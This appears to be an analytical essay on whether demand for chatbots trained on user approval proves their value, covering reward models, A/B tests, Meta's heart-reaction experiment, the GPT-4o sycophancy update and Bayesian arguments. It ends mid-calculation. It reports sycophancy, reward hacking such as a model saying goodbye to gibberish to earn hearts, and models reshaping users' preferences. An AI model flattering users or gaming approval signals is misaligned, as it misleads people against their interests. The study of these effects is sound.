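# When user demand for an AI model is a product of the model's own training

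## The question and the terms it needs

When many people want a product, that is usually evidence that the product is good for something. The inference is less straightforward for AI chatbots, because the companies that make them train them partly on their users' approval. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to give answers that users like, among other goals. When it retires a model, some users protest, as they did over GPT-4o in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in November 2026 (Blake 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). The protesters offer their own demand as proof of a product's worth. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), for example, cites customers who "use, value, and depend upon" a voice feature that OpenAI plans to switch off. But a company that trains a model until people like it should expect them to like it, and to miss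 it, whether or not the model did them much good. The question is how much such protests can prove about a model's worth.

### How approval enters the training

A chatbot starts as a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages of training. Engineers first train the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The scores, called reward signals, can reflect correctness, safety and how much users like the answers, and the weight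 engineers give to each shapes how the finished model behaves.

No company can have a person score every answer, so engineers train a second program, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw two possible answers at the same point in a conversation and ranked them by how engaging they were. The reward model gives each answer y in a conversation x a number r(x, y), and the engineers fitted those numbers so that

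P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. The formula takes into account which answer the annotator preferred but not why, so an answer that won because it was perceptive gets the same credit as one that won because it was flattering.

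Approval training means adjusting a model to produce more of the responses that users rate highly, choose or return to. Developers can rely on it to different degrees. Meta used annotators' rankings as the main reward and users' own behaviour only as a supplement, because its engineers found the behaviour data noisy even after heavy filtering.

### What users do, and what it records

A demand signal is anything users do that someone reads as wanting a model. The signals differ a good deal in what they record.

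| Demand signal | What it directly records | The usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One click on one answer, by a user who chose to click | The answer was helpful, or something went wrong |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer a person preferred on reading both | The chosen answer was better |
| Continuing the chat | Another message within a set time (ten minutes at Meta) | The answer was engaging and satisfying |
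| Asking for a retry | A request for a different answer to the same prompt | The first answer disappointed |
| Return visit | Use of the product on a later day | The product is useful |
| Payment | A subscription bought or renewed | The help is worth its price |
| Petition or protest | Objections from people who want to keep a model | The model is valuable and hard to replace |

The right-hand column is always an inference. OpenAI makes this inference explicitly in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The same post acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and promises better measures of long-term usefulness than whether someone liked an answer in the moment. Even feedback that accurately reflects users' dissatisfaction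 may do little to improve a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) traced most of the complaints that users type into their conversations to an unsatisfying answer, but training on such feedback raised scores on one benchmark and brought no gain on a harder one.

The industry gives particular weight to whether users return, which it calls retention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines day-X retention as the fraction of users who use the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start on 1 March and 200 of them chat on 31 March, day-30 retention is 20%. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the rate of daily and weekly return had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and that in October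 a company memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Chai Research, the chatbot company behind the definition of day-X retention, acknowledged in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) that retention may not match what is truly of interest. It added the average time each visitor spends, which is hardly a closer measure of benefit to users.

A company runs an A/B test to find out whether a new model raises any of these numbers. It assigns users at random to the new model or the current one and compares what the two groups do. Meta typically gave each group 10% of its traffic and measured the results over a week. It tracked engagement breadth, roughly the share of days on which the average user was active, and engagement depth, the amount of use among those who were active at all. Seven of the eight models Meta released after launch raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth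 by up to 19.4%.

Because chance alone decides who gets which model, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the model. This rules out many rival explanations, such as a holiday or an advertising campaign, but it doesn't show why the model had that effect. People may have come back because the new model solved more of their problems or because it was more flattering, and the lift would look the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) makes the point formally for media platforms. In its mathematical model, users do things in the moment that conflict with what they actually want, and some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy.

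### Three senses of value

Value here means what a model does for its users, and it has three senses: how useful the model is for tasks, how it affects users' wellbeing, and what users would endorse on informed reflection.

Suppose a man plans to leave a salaried job to open a bicycle repair shop, and he asks a chatbot to check his first-year budget. He has forgotten the rent for the winter months. The chatbot praises his courage, calls the budget sound and misses the gap. He enjoys the answer, clicks the thumbs-up and comes back the next day for help with a name, so every demand signal he leaves is positive. But the answer fails to help with the task, and it leaves him worse off, because he resigns and runs out of money in January. He would not endorse the answer on reflection either, because if he knew about the missing rent, he would want the chatbot to have mentioned it.

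Help can also meet one of these senses without meeting another. If the chatbot had found the missing rent at three in the morning, in the tenth such session that week, it would have done the task but kept him from sleeping. Or he might study the corrected budget, see that the shop will make him poorer and more anxious, and still want help opening it. The help he endorses may then lower his wellbeing, at least on some accounts of it.

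Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define wellbeing as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than their mood at the time. The outcomes they suggest looking for include reduced regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. These appear days or weeks after the conversation, when nobody is asking for a rating. As for reflection, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, which a person's choices show, from informed preferences and from interests. Revealed preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people may have fitted them to what was on offer. Adaptive preferences matter most here because a chatbot is part of what is on offer.

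### The loop, and where it can go wrong

Put together, the pieces form a loop:

1. Users talk to the current model and leave signals behind: they rate answers, choose between them, keep chatting, come back.
2. The company converts those signals into rewards and trains a new version that earns more of them.
3. The company tries the new version in an A/B test and, if users respond well, releases it to everyone.
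4. Users live with the new version for a while, and their habits, expectations and tastes adjust to it.
5. The same users, now somewhat different, rate again.

In 2023, Irvine and colleagues proposed such a "data fly-wheel" as future work. Meta went through 15 versions of its characters between January 2024 and April 2025. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses in the coding tool Cursor into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

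A demand signal is contaminated if the model's training has raised it in some way other than by raising value. This can happen at two places in the loop.

Training a model on users' ratings can exploit their tastes, which means winning their approval by satisfying tastes they already have, such as a liking for agreement, without helping them. The most familiar result is sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Exploiting tastes doesn't require users to change. Appealing to an existing taste isn't always exploitation, since people also like clear explanations and are usually better off for getting them.

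The other is the step in which users adjust to the model. If a model changes people's tastes so that they come to want what it offers, later ratings come from people it has already influenced. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a toy example to show how training could reward this. An AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob objects at first and scores the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further exposure at +100. The total is +100 after three rounds and +800 after ten. If training simply adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the best policy over any run longer than two rounds is to influence him every time, even if nobody intends this and Bob originally wanted never to see such material. Carroll and colleagues argue that many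 current training methods for chatbots carry similar incentives. They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a change of taste is bad.

There is some evidence that chatbots change people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held even among people who had initially asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Participants in the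 short experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so part of the shift may be ordinary learning about an unfamiliar option. Comparing the AI with a stranger also cannot isolate the effect of the AI's training.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is more relevant because it compares AIs that differ in manner. For three weeks, 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People normally prefer to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Feeling understood was the main explanation for this small effect, and greater certainty did not explain it.

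### Why demand deserves a hearing

This matters because there is ordinarily a strong case for trusting demand as evidence. Users know which answers saved them an afternoon and which model they could talk to after a bad day, and a developer can't learn either from test scores. Companies that ignore this knowledge make mistakes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people's work depended on. Anyone who overrules users for the sake of their real interests also needs a better source of information about those interests than the users themselves, and it is not obvious who has one.

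Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model can cheat more easily on an artificial test than with real users who have work to do. In their A/B test, training on users' responses made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better.

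The doubt is about that "if". A programmer who keeps an edit can usually check it outside the conversation by running the code. Someone who has formed an attachment to a model often has no comparable check. Attachment here means a bond that shows in distress at losing the model and reluctance to accept a substitute. The person's loyalty may reflect months of real help, but it may also be partly a product of the training. In that case it calls for discounting, which means giving the signal less weight, by an amount that someone would have to estimate.

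## How training on approval can raise demand without raising value

Approval training fits a score to people's choices, then adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. Neither step measures whether an answer helped the person who chose it. If people tend to choose answers with a certain trait, training will therefore make that trait more common whether or not it helps anyone, and people who already liked the trait will like the chatbot more.

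### From choices to scores to behaviour

Statisticians call the formula that Meta fitted to its annotators' rankings the Bradley–Terry model. To fit it, engineers take each comparison in their data, label the chosen answer w and the rejected one l, and compute

loss = −ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

Developers adjust the reward model to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss is only 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, but 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so most of the correction goes to cases where the scores contradict what people chose.

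Suppose two answers are alike except that A opens by praising the user's idea, and people choose A in a share p of comparisons. The average loss is smallest when the predicted chance equals p, which happens when

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If A wins 60% of the time, praise is worth ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points.

In the second step, engineers adjust the chatbot to raise its average score. They usually add a penalty for departing from the model they started with, because a chatbot trained on the score alone tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual aim is to maximise

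average score − β × divergence from the starting model,

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and a smaller β means a looser restraint. This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the starting model's probability of giving each answer y by exp(r(x, y) / β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. For the two answers above, the result is

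new odds of A against B = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

If the starting model opens with praise in 10% of its answers, the odds of praise are 1 to 9. With β = 1, training raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, and praise appears in about 14% of answers. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, roughly 58, so a mild 60-to-40 preference among users puts praise in 86.5% of answers. Users who preferred the plain answer get praise too, because they use the same model. Real training only approximates this solution, but it pushes in the same direction.

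The calculation uses only one fact about praise, which is p, the share of comparisons it wins. A clear explanation that wins 60% of comparisons gets the same boost as praise that wins 60%. The method often works well because people can recognise much of what is good for them. But if users can't tell which of two legal citations is accurate, accuracy wins about half the time and gets no boost. If a trait is helpful but unwelcome, its p is below one half and training makes it rarer. For example, the man with the bicycle repair shop might well prefer the answer that calls his budget sound to the one that points out the missing rent.

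How much harm this does depends on who rates the answers and which traits tend to occur together. Annotators told to check facts will give different scores from users who tap a button at the end of a chat. If the answers people like also tend to be more helpful, training on approval could increase both approval and helpfulness, but the algebra can't establish whether this is the case.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

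Companies have been trying versions of this on live users for several years. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. A small open model, GPT-J, wrote candidate replies, and the system rejected those that the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this filtering lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Neither figure measures how much users benefited.

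A later experiment at Meta is more informative because it tracked something besides approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love", reaction that people can leave on answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Users leave one on about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, because hearts don't come with the rejected alternatives needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version produced in A/B tests. But the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

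Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Training also rewarded all three for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness score came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to expert annotators' choices. For each prompt, the system generated four answers and trained the chatbot on the one with the highest score. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million real prompts.

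| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts, against baseline | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to about 1,100 in one case and 1,280 in the other, gains of about 10% and 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%.

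Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16% as hearts rose. These percentages mean little, because adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score would change them without changing any predictions. The baseline's lead of 0.25 points over the aggressive version means that annotators like those who supplied the training data would probably prefer the baseline in about 56% of comparisons. That is a modest loss, but it came with a 28% rise in approval.

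The researchers had generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. But a correlation among the answers a chatbot already gives may not hold for the answers that training produces, because training favours whatever raises the score most easily. Here that was mostly tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the trained chatbots said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the aggressive version answered a series of gibberish messages with a cheerful farewell each time. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

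Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These are also the uses in which people seem most likely to form attachments.

It is less clear whether the training brought anyone back. Before the experiment, Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning, after adjustment for first-day usage. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have done more of both. For the A/B test, the researchers reported the effect on hearts but not on retention. They caution that long-term signals such as retention are harder to predict from individual answers, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations could plausibly lose users. Training on one demand signal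 can therefore contaminate that signal without raising the others.

### GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices at a much larger scale. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in 2026, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' preferences. An earlier Journal report put the number at millions a day and said OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization" internally. It also said that early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's own tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. The model was still popular with users, and people at the company credited it with contributing to big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

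So greater capability of the kind those tests measure probably doesn't explain the model's appeal. The appeal could still have come from value, though. Most people don't use a chatbot for hard science problems, and an answer can become easier to follow or better suited to the person asking without becoming more accurate. ChatGPT was also changing in other ways during those years, so we can't tell from its growth how much effect the training had.

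The update of April 2025 is better documented. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had produced many candidate versions, and that in A/B tests users preferred the answers of one that came to be called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user.

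OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh good numbers against the impressions of a few experienced people. It went with the numbers and completed the release on 25 April. Within two days it had decided to withdraw the update, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several changes went in at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal alone, and OpenAI later said only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

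The outcry over the update removed the flattery that users could easily see and left the subtler kind in place, so the quick withdrawal is weak evidence that demand corrects itself. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who posted absurd examples in public, such as a chatbot reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The A/B tests had favored the update. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as Altman conceded at the time when he described the last couple of updates as "too sycophant-y and annoying", and it again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

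OpenAI has since changed how it reviews new models, but it did not stop training on users' reactions. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* relays a later Journal report on a memo from Altman. In the memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people choose.

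### What people reward when they ask for advice

Flattery is harder to laugh off when people ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative, whether they were right to walk out, or what to write to their mother. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how users rate such conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had a Claude model classify each one for its potential to disempower the user, meaning that it could leave them with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the baseline share across all rated interactions.

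The table shows these comparisons alongside Anthropic's figures for how often the severe form of each kind of potential occurs in ordinary use. Those figures come from a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential in ordinary use | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
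| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Users approved more often than usual of conversations that had the potential to disempower them, whichever kind of disempowerment was involved. In the last column, ratings fell where users had visibly acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed high where users had come to believe something false. The classifier often identified distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The drop in ratings is therefore partly circular as evidence that people mark a conversation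 down once they discover it has harmed them. The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to attribute to the classifier's method. A person who has accepted a conspiracy theory with the chatbot's encouragement has no reason to complain, so nobody could detect the problem from ratings alone.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their data. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't be traced to a particular answer. People who leave ratings are a self-selected group. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer at the same moment. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance might rate it highly whatever it says. But the researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, which makes it less likely that the topic alone explains it.

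The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into giving such answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that scored highest with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from larger batches did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Users' raw approval seems to favour these answers, but the test shows that a company can build a reward model that doesn't amplify this preference much, although this one didn't reduce it much either.

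Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, supply the comparison that the ratings lack. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with an AI. Chance decided whether the AI endorsed their behaviour, at about the rate of leading commercial models, or did not. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the endorsing AI:

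- judged themselves more in the right, by 1.03 points
- were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points
- rated the answers as better, by 0.46 points
- were more inclined to come back with similar questions, by 0.61 points.

They also placed more trust in both the AI's competence and its integrity.

Here the same randomised change raised several demand signals and made people less inclined to mend a relationship. Whether this lowered value depends on whether they had something to apologise for. In the two experiments with written scenarios, online readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects went in the same direction. In the live conversations, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, and some participants were presumably in the right.

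The experiment also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The result may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. The distinction hardly matters for approval training, because in either case people prefer the agreeable answer in more than half the comparisons.

Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that they valued its response as an outside opinion, rather than knowingly choosing comfort over advice. If so, part of their approval rested on a mistake about what the AI had given them. Some would presumably lower their ratings if they learned that the AI would have endorsed nearly anything they had done.

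### Warmth as a benefit

One objection is that people turn to chatbots for comfort as well as information, and a kind answer may be the help a lonely or frightened person came for. On this view, a rise in hearts in companionship chats means that users are better off, and it should not be discounted. Some users of GPT-4o describe benefits far larger than a pleasant tone. One man told the Journal, in the article that To Vima carried, that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. The same article reports 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users. Individual accounts therefore include both benefits and harms, but it would be wrong to assume that the benefits are imaginary.

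The objection does limit what Meta's results can prove. Annotators produced the helpfulness score by comparing answers in general conversation, reasoning and following instructions. A chatbot that cheered people up could lose points on that score and still do them good. The experiment did not measure users' wellbeing, so some of the extra hearts may reflect real comfort.

The objection is less persuasive as a defence of sycophancy, because warmth and agreement are different things. Cheng and colleagues varied them separately in one of their scenario experiments, with 804 participants. Each person read a reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or did not, in a style that was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Agreement made people rate the reply more highly and made them more inclined to use the AI again. Warmth had no significant effect on either, or on how far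 people thought themselves in the right. Its only detectable effect was to reduce the difference that agreement made to trust in the AI's integrity. The experiment shows that agreement can win approval without warmth, though participants were reading about an imagined quarrel and the result may not carry over to someone in distress.

Approval training has no reliable way to separate warmth from agreeableness. If the warm answers in the data are also mostly the agreeable ones, each heart a user gives rewards both traits. A chatbot could be kind to the man with the repair shop and still tell him the bad news about the rent, and he might be grateful. But training will favour that answer only if users choose it over a kind answer that leaves out the bad news. Where the goal is comfort, a developer could measure it more directly, for example by checking whether lonely users are less lonely a month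 later.

### Exploited tastes and changed tastes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tastes that people already had. Cheng and colleagues' participants interacted with the AI once, and a chatbot is hardly needed to make people like being told they are right. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, so each group had the same tastes on average, and the simplest explanation for the extra hearts is that some versions suited those tastes better. In terms of the Bradley–Terry model, the scores stay fixed and the chatbot's answers move towards the ones that score well.

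If people's tastes changed, the scores would change too. Suppose an answer with praise beats a plain one 60% of the time among new users, and 70% of the time among the same people after a month with a flattering chatbot. Praise's advantage in score would grow from 0.41 points to 0.85, so the next round of training would reinforce praise more strongly.

Researchers could test whether a flattering chatbot changes its users' taste or exploits a taste they already have. They would randomly assign people to a flattering or a plain chatbot for several weeks, then show both groups the same pairs of answers without revealing which model wrote them. If the flattering chatbot's users now choose praise more often than the other group, the chatbot has changed their taste. If the two groups choose alike but the first group still uses its chatbot more, the chatbot is exploiting a taste that both groups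 share. Repeating the test some weeks after everyone has stopped using the chatbots would help distinguish a lasting change from a passing habit.

Trends in use are poor evidence that a model's training has created demand for it. People may return more often because they have learned what a chatbot is good at, and those who dislike it leave, which makes the remaining users look more enthusiastic over time. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as one would expect if users were coming to prefer deference. But they could not rule out other explanations. Users may have become more willing to discuss vulnerable moments, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Models also made fewer basic errors, which may have reduced complaints about them and left personal conversations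 as a larger share of the sample. Mental health conversations were more common in the months when more of them had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92, but this is also weak evidence, because two quantities that both rise over a year will usually correlate strongly.

Two experiments come closer to testing whether an AI can change its users' tastes, because both lasted long enough for tastes to shift. In one, three weeks with a sycophantic AI slightly weakened people's preference for confiding in friends and family. The other was a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI. The three-week study measured whom people wanted to talk to, so it leaves open whether they had also acquired a stronger taste for agreement, the change that would feed back into the next round of approval training.

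If a chatbot exploits a taste its users already have, they can often correct the signal themselves once they have the facts, as the man with the repair shop probably would. Asking users to reconsider is a weaker check if the chatbot has changed their taste, because they may be judging by preferences it gave them. The developer would then also need to know what those users wanted before they started using the chatbot, or what similar people who have never used it want.

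## How much demand still proves once a model has been trained to attract it

A company can raise demand for a model without making the model any better for its users. It doesn't follow that demand proves nothing. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. Demand is evidence that a model is valuable only if demand is likelier when the model is valuable than when it is not.
2. Approval training makes demand likely whether or not the model is valuable.
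3. So demand for a model that a company has trained in this way is weak evidence that the model is valuable.

Here, a model is "valuable" if most of its regular users are better off with it than without it, and there is "demand" for it if at least a fifth of new users still use it a month later. Other definitions would work if they were used consistently.

### The evidence before and after training

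The first premise follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In terms of odds, the theorem is

odds of value, given demand = odds of value beforehand × P(demand | value) / P(demand | no value),

where P(demand | value) is the chance of seeing demand if the model is valuable. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, demand is equally likely either way, and seeing it should change nobody's mind.

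Suppose someone initially gives a model a 50% chance of being valuable. The probabilities of demand below are invented to illustrate how training could change the strength of demand as evidence of that value.

| | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of demand if the model is valuable | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of demand if it is not | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.25 |
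| Probability of value if demand appears | 80% | About 56% |
| Probability of value if demand does not appear | 20% | About 17% |

Before training, demand is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely for a valuable model as for a worthless one, so observing demand turns even odds that the model is valuable into 4 to 1, or 80%. After training, demand is only 0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25 times as likely for the valuable model, so even odds become 5 to 4, or about 56%. The evidence is weaker because the chance of demand has grown much more for the worthless model, from 0.2 to 0.76, than for the valuable one, from 0.8 to 0.95.

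The inference from demand to value fails even if getting what you want is part of being well off. Someone who holds that respectable view of wellbeing might reject the first premise, because demand would then be a small part of the value and not just a sign of it. But a person can want to open a chatbot every night and also want, more seriously, to get enough sleep. We would still need to find out whether satisfying the first desire serves the rest of what the person wants.

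### How easily a worthless model could attract demand

The second premise is harder to assess. Demand that is likely either way can still be some evidence of value, since 0.95 is more than 0.76. But the sceptic only needs that evidence to be weak, and it is weak if a worthless model would probably attract the demand too. Let q be the chance that it would. A valuable model's chance of attracting the demand can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/q. If q is 0.76, demand can raise a 50% probability that the model is valuable to at most 57%. The maximum is 67% if q is 0.5, and 83% if q is 0.2.

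The dispute is therefore about the size of q, and there is no good estimate of it for any chatbot. Experiments so far have measured how much training changes a signal rather than q itself. When Meta trained a model on "Love" reactions, for example, those reactions rose by 28% while annotators' helpfulness scores fell. A rise of that size would take a poor model past a bar set slightly above its previous level, but not if people would be impressed only by a doubling.

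q probably varies a great deal with what people use a model for. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether an edit works, so a model that writes broken code will have trouble keeping programmers, even if its manner is pleasant. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner finds out years later, if ever, whether the advice was good. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger for companionship and personal advice than for programming, even when people use the same model for both, and a figure for total users doesn't separate these uses.

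One user's loyalty may be weak evidence, and the loyalty of millions adds less to it than their number suggests, because the same training shaped the model they all use. If their signals were independent, ten of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would multiply to about 9.3 and raise a probability of 50% to about 90%. But if the model's flattery wins over the first thousand users, it will probably win over many of the next thousand too, so their loyalty adds little evidence.

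### Weak evidence and missing demand

The sceptic's argument shows that this popularity is weak evidence of value, but it doesn't support the further conclusion, drawn by some critics of AI companies, that the popularity shows something is wrong. In the example, demand after training still raises the probability that the model is valuable from 50% to 56%. Demand would count against a model only if worthless models attracted it more often than valuable ones. That might happen if developers relied on flattery mainly when they had little else to offer, but someone would have to show that they do.

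Popularity is weaker evidence of a model's value when the model was trained to attract demand, but it doesn't cancel other evidence. Someone who has tested such a model on their own work for a year, and thinks it is 90% likely to be valuable, should move to about 92% on learning that it is popular.

A lack of demand is much more informative than its presence. In the example after training, demand raises the estimate by 6 percentage points, while its absence lowers it by 33. The revised probability, averaged over both outcomes, must equal the original 50%. Since demand appears 85.5% of the time, its appearance can raise the estimate only slightly, and its rare absence must lower it a lot to balance that. If a company trains a chatbot hard to keep its users and they leave anyway, that is a bad sign about the chatbot, unless a price rise or a cheaper rival explains it.

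A lack of demand is also slightly stronger evidence against a model's value than it was before training, since it now lowers the probability that the model is valuable to 17% instead of 20%. This result depends on the figures. Suppose training creates demand for 70% of the valuable models that would otherwise have had none, and for 70% of the worthless ones. The chance of no demand then falls from 0.2 to 0.06 for valuable models and from 0.8 to 0.24 for worthless ones. The ratio is still 1 to 4, so a lack of demand is the same evidence as before. It becomes stronger evidence only if training creates demand for a larger share of the valuable models than of the worthless ones, which seems plausible because a useful model gives people a reason to stay once its manner has drawn them in.

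The example holds the starting probability at 50%, as though training changed what people do but not how helpful the model is. If people often approve of answers because the answers helped them, training on approval will also make the model more helpful. Suppose this raises the starting probability from 50% to 65%. Demand with a ratio of 1.25 then raises it to about 70%. Demand is still equally weak evidence, but the final probability is higher than the sceptic's 56%. The 65% would need support from something other than demand, or the reasoning would be circular.

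### Picking the most popular of a hundred candidates

The discussion so far has assumed a single model. Companies more often choose among many versions, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the selection itself makes the chosen version's popularity misleading.

Suppose a company scores 100 candidate models by how much users want them. Each candidate's score S is the sum of its value V and its appeal A, which covers everything apart from value that makes people want the model. Across candidates, V and A are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero, so a typical candidate has V = 0. V has variance 1 and A has variance σ². The company can see only S, and it picks the candidate with the highest score.

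The calculation takes three steps.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 1 + σ². The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected winning score is therefore 2.51 × √(1 + σ²).
2. Value makes up a fraction 1 / (1 + σ²) of the variance in scores. For normal distributions, the expected value of a candidate with score s is that same fraction of s, or s / (1 + σ²).
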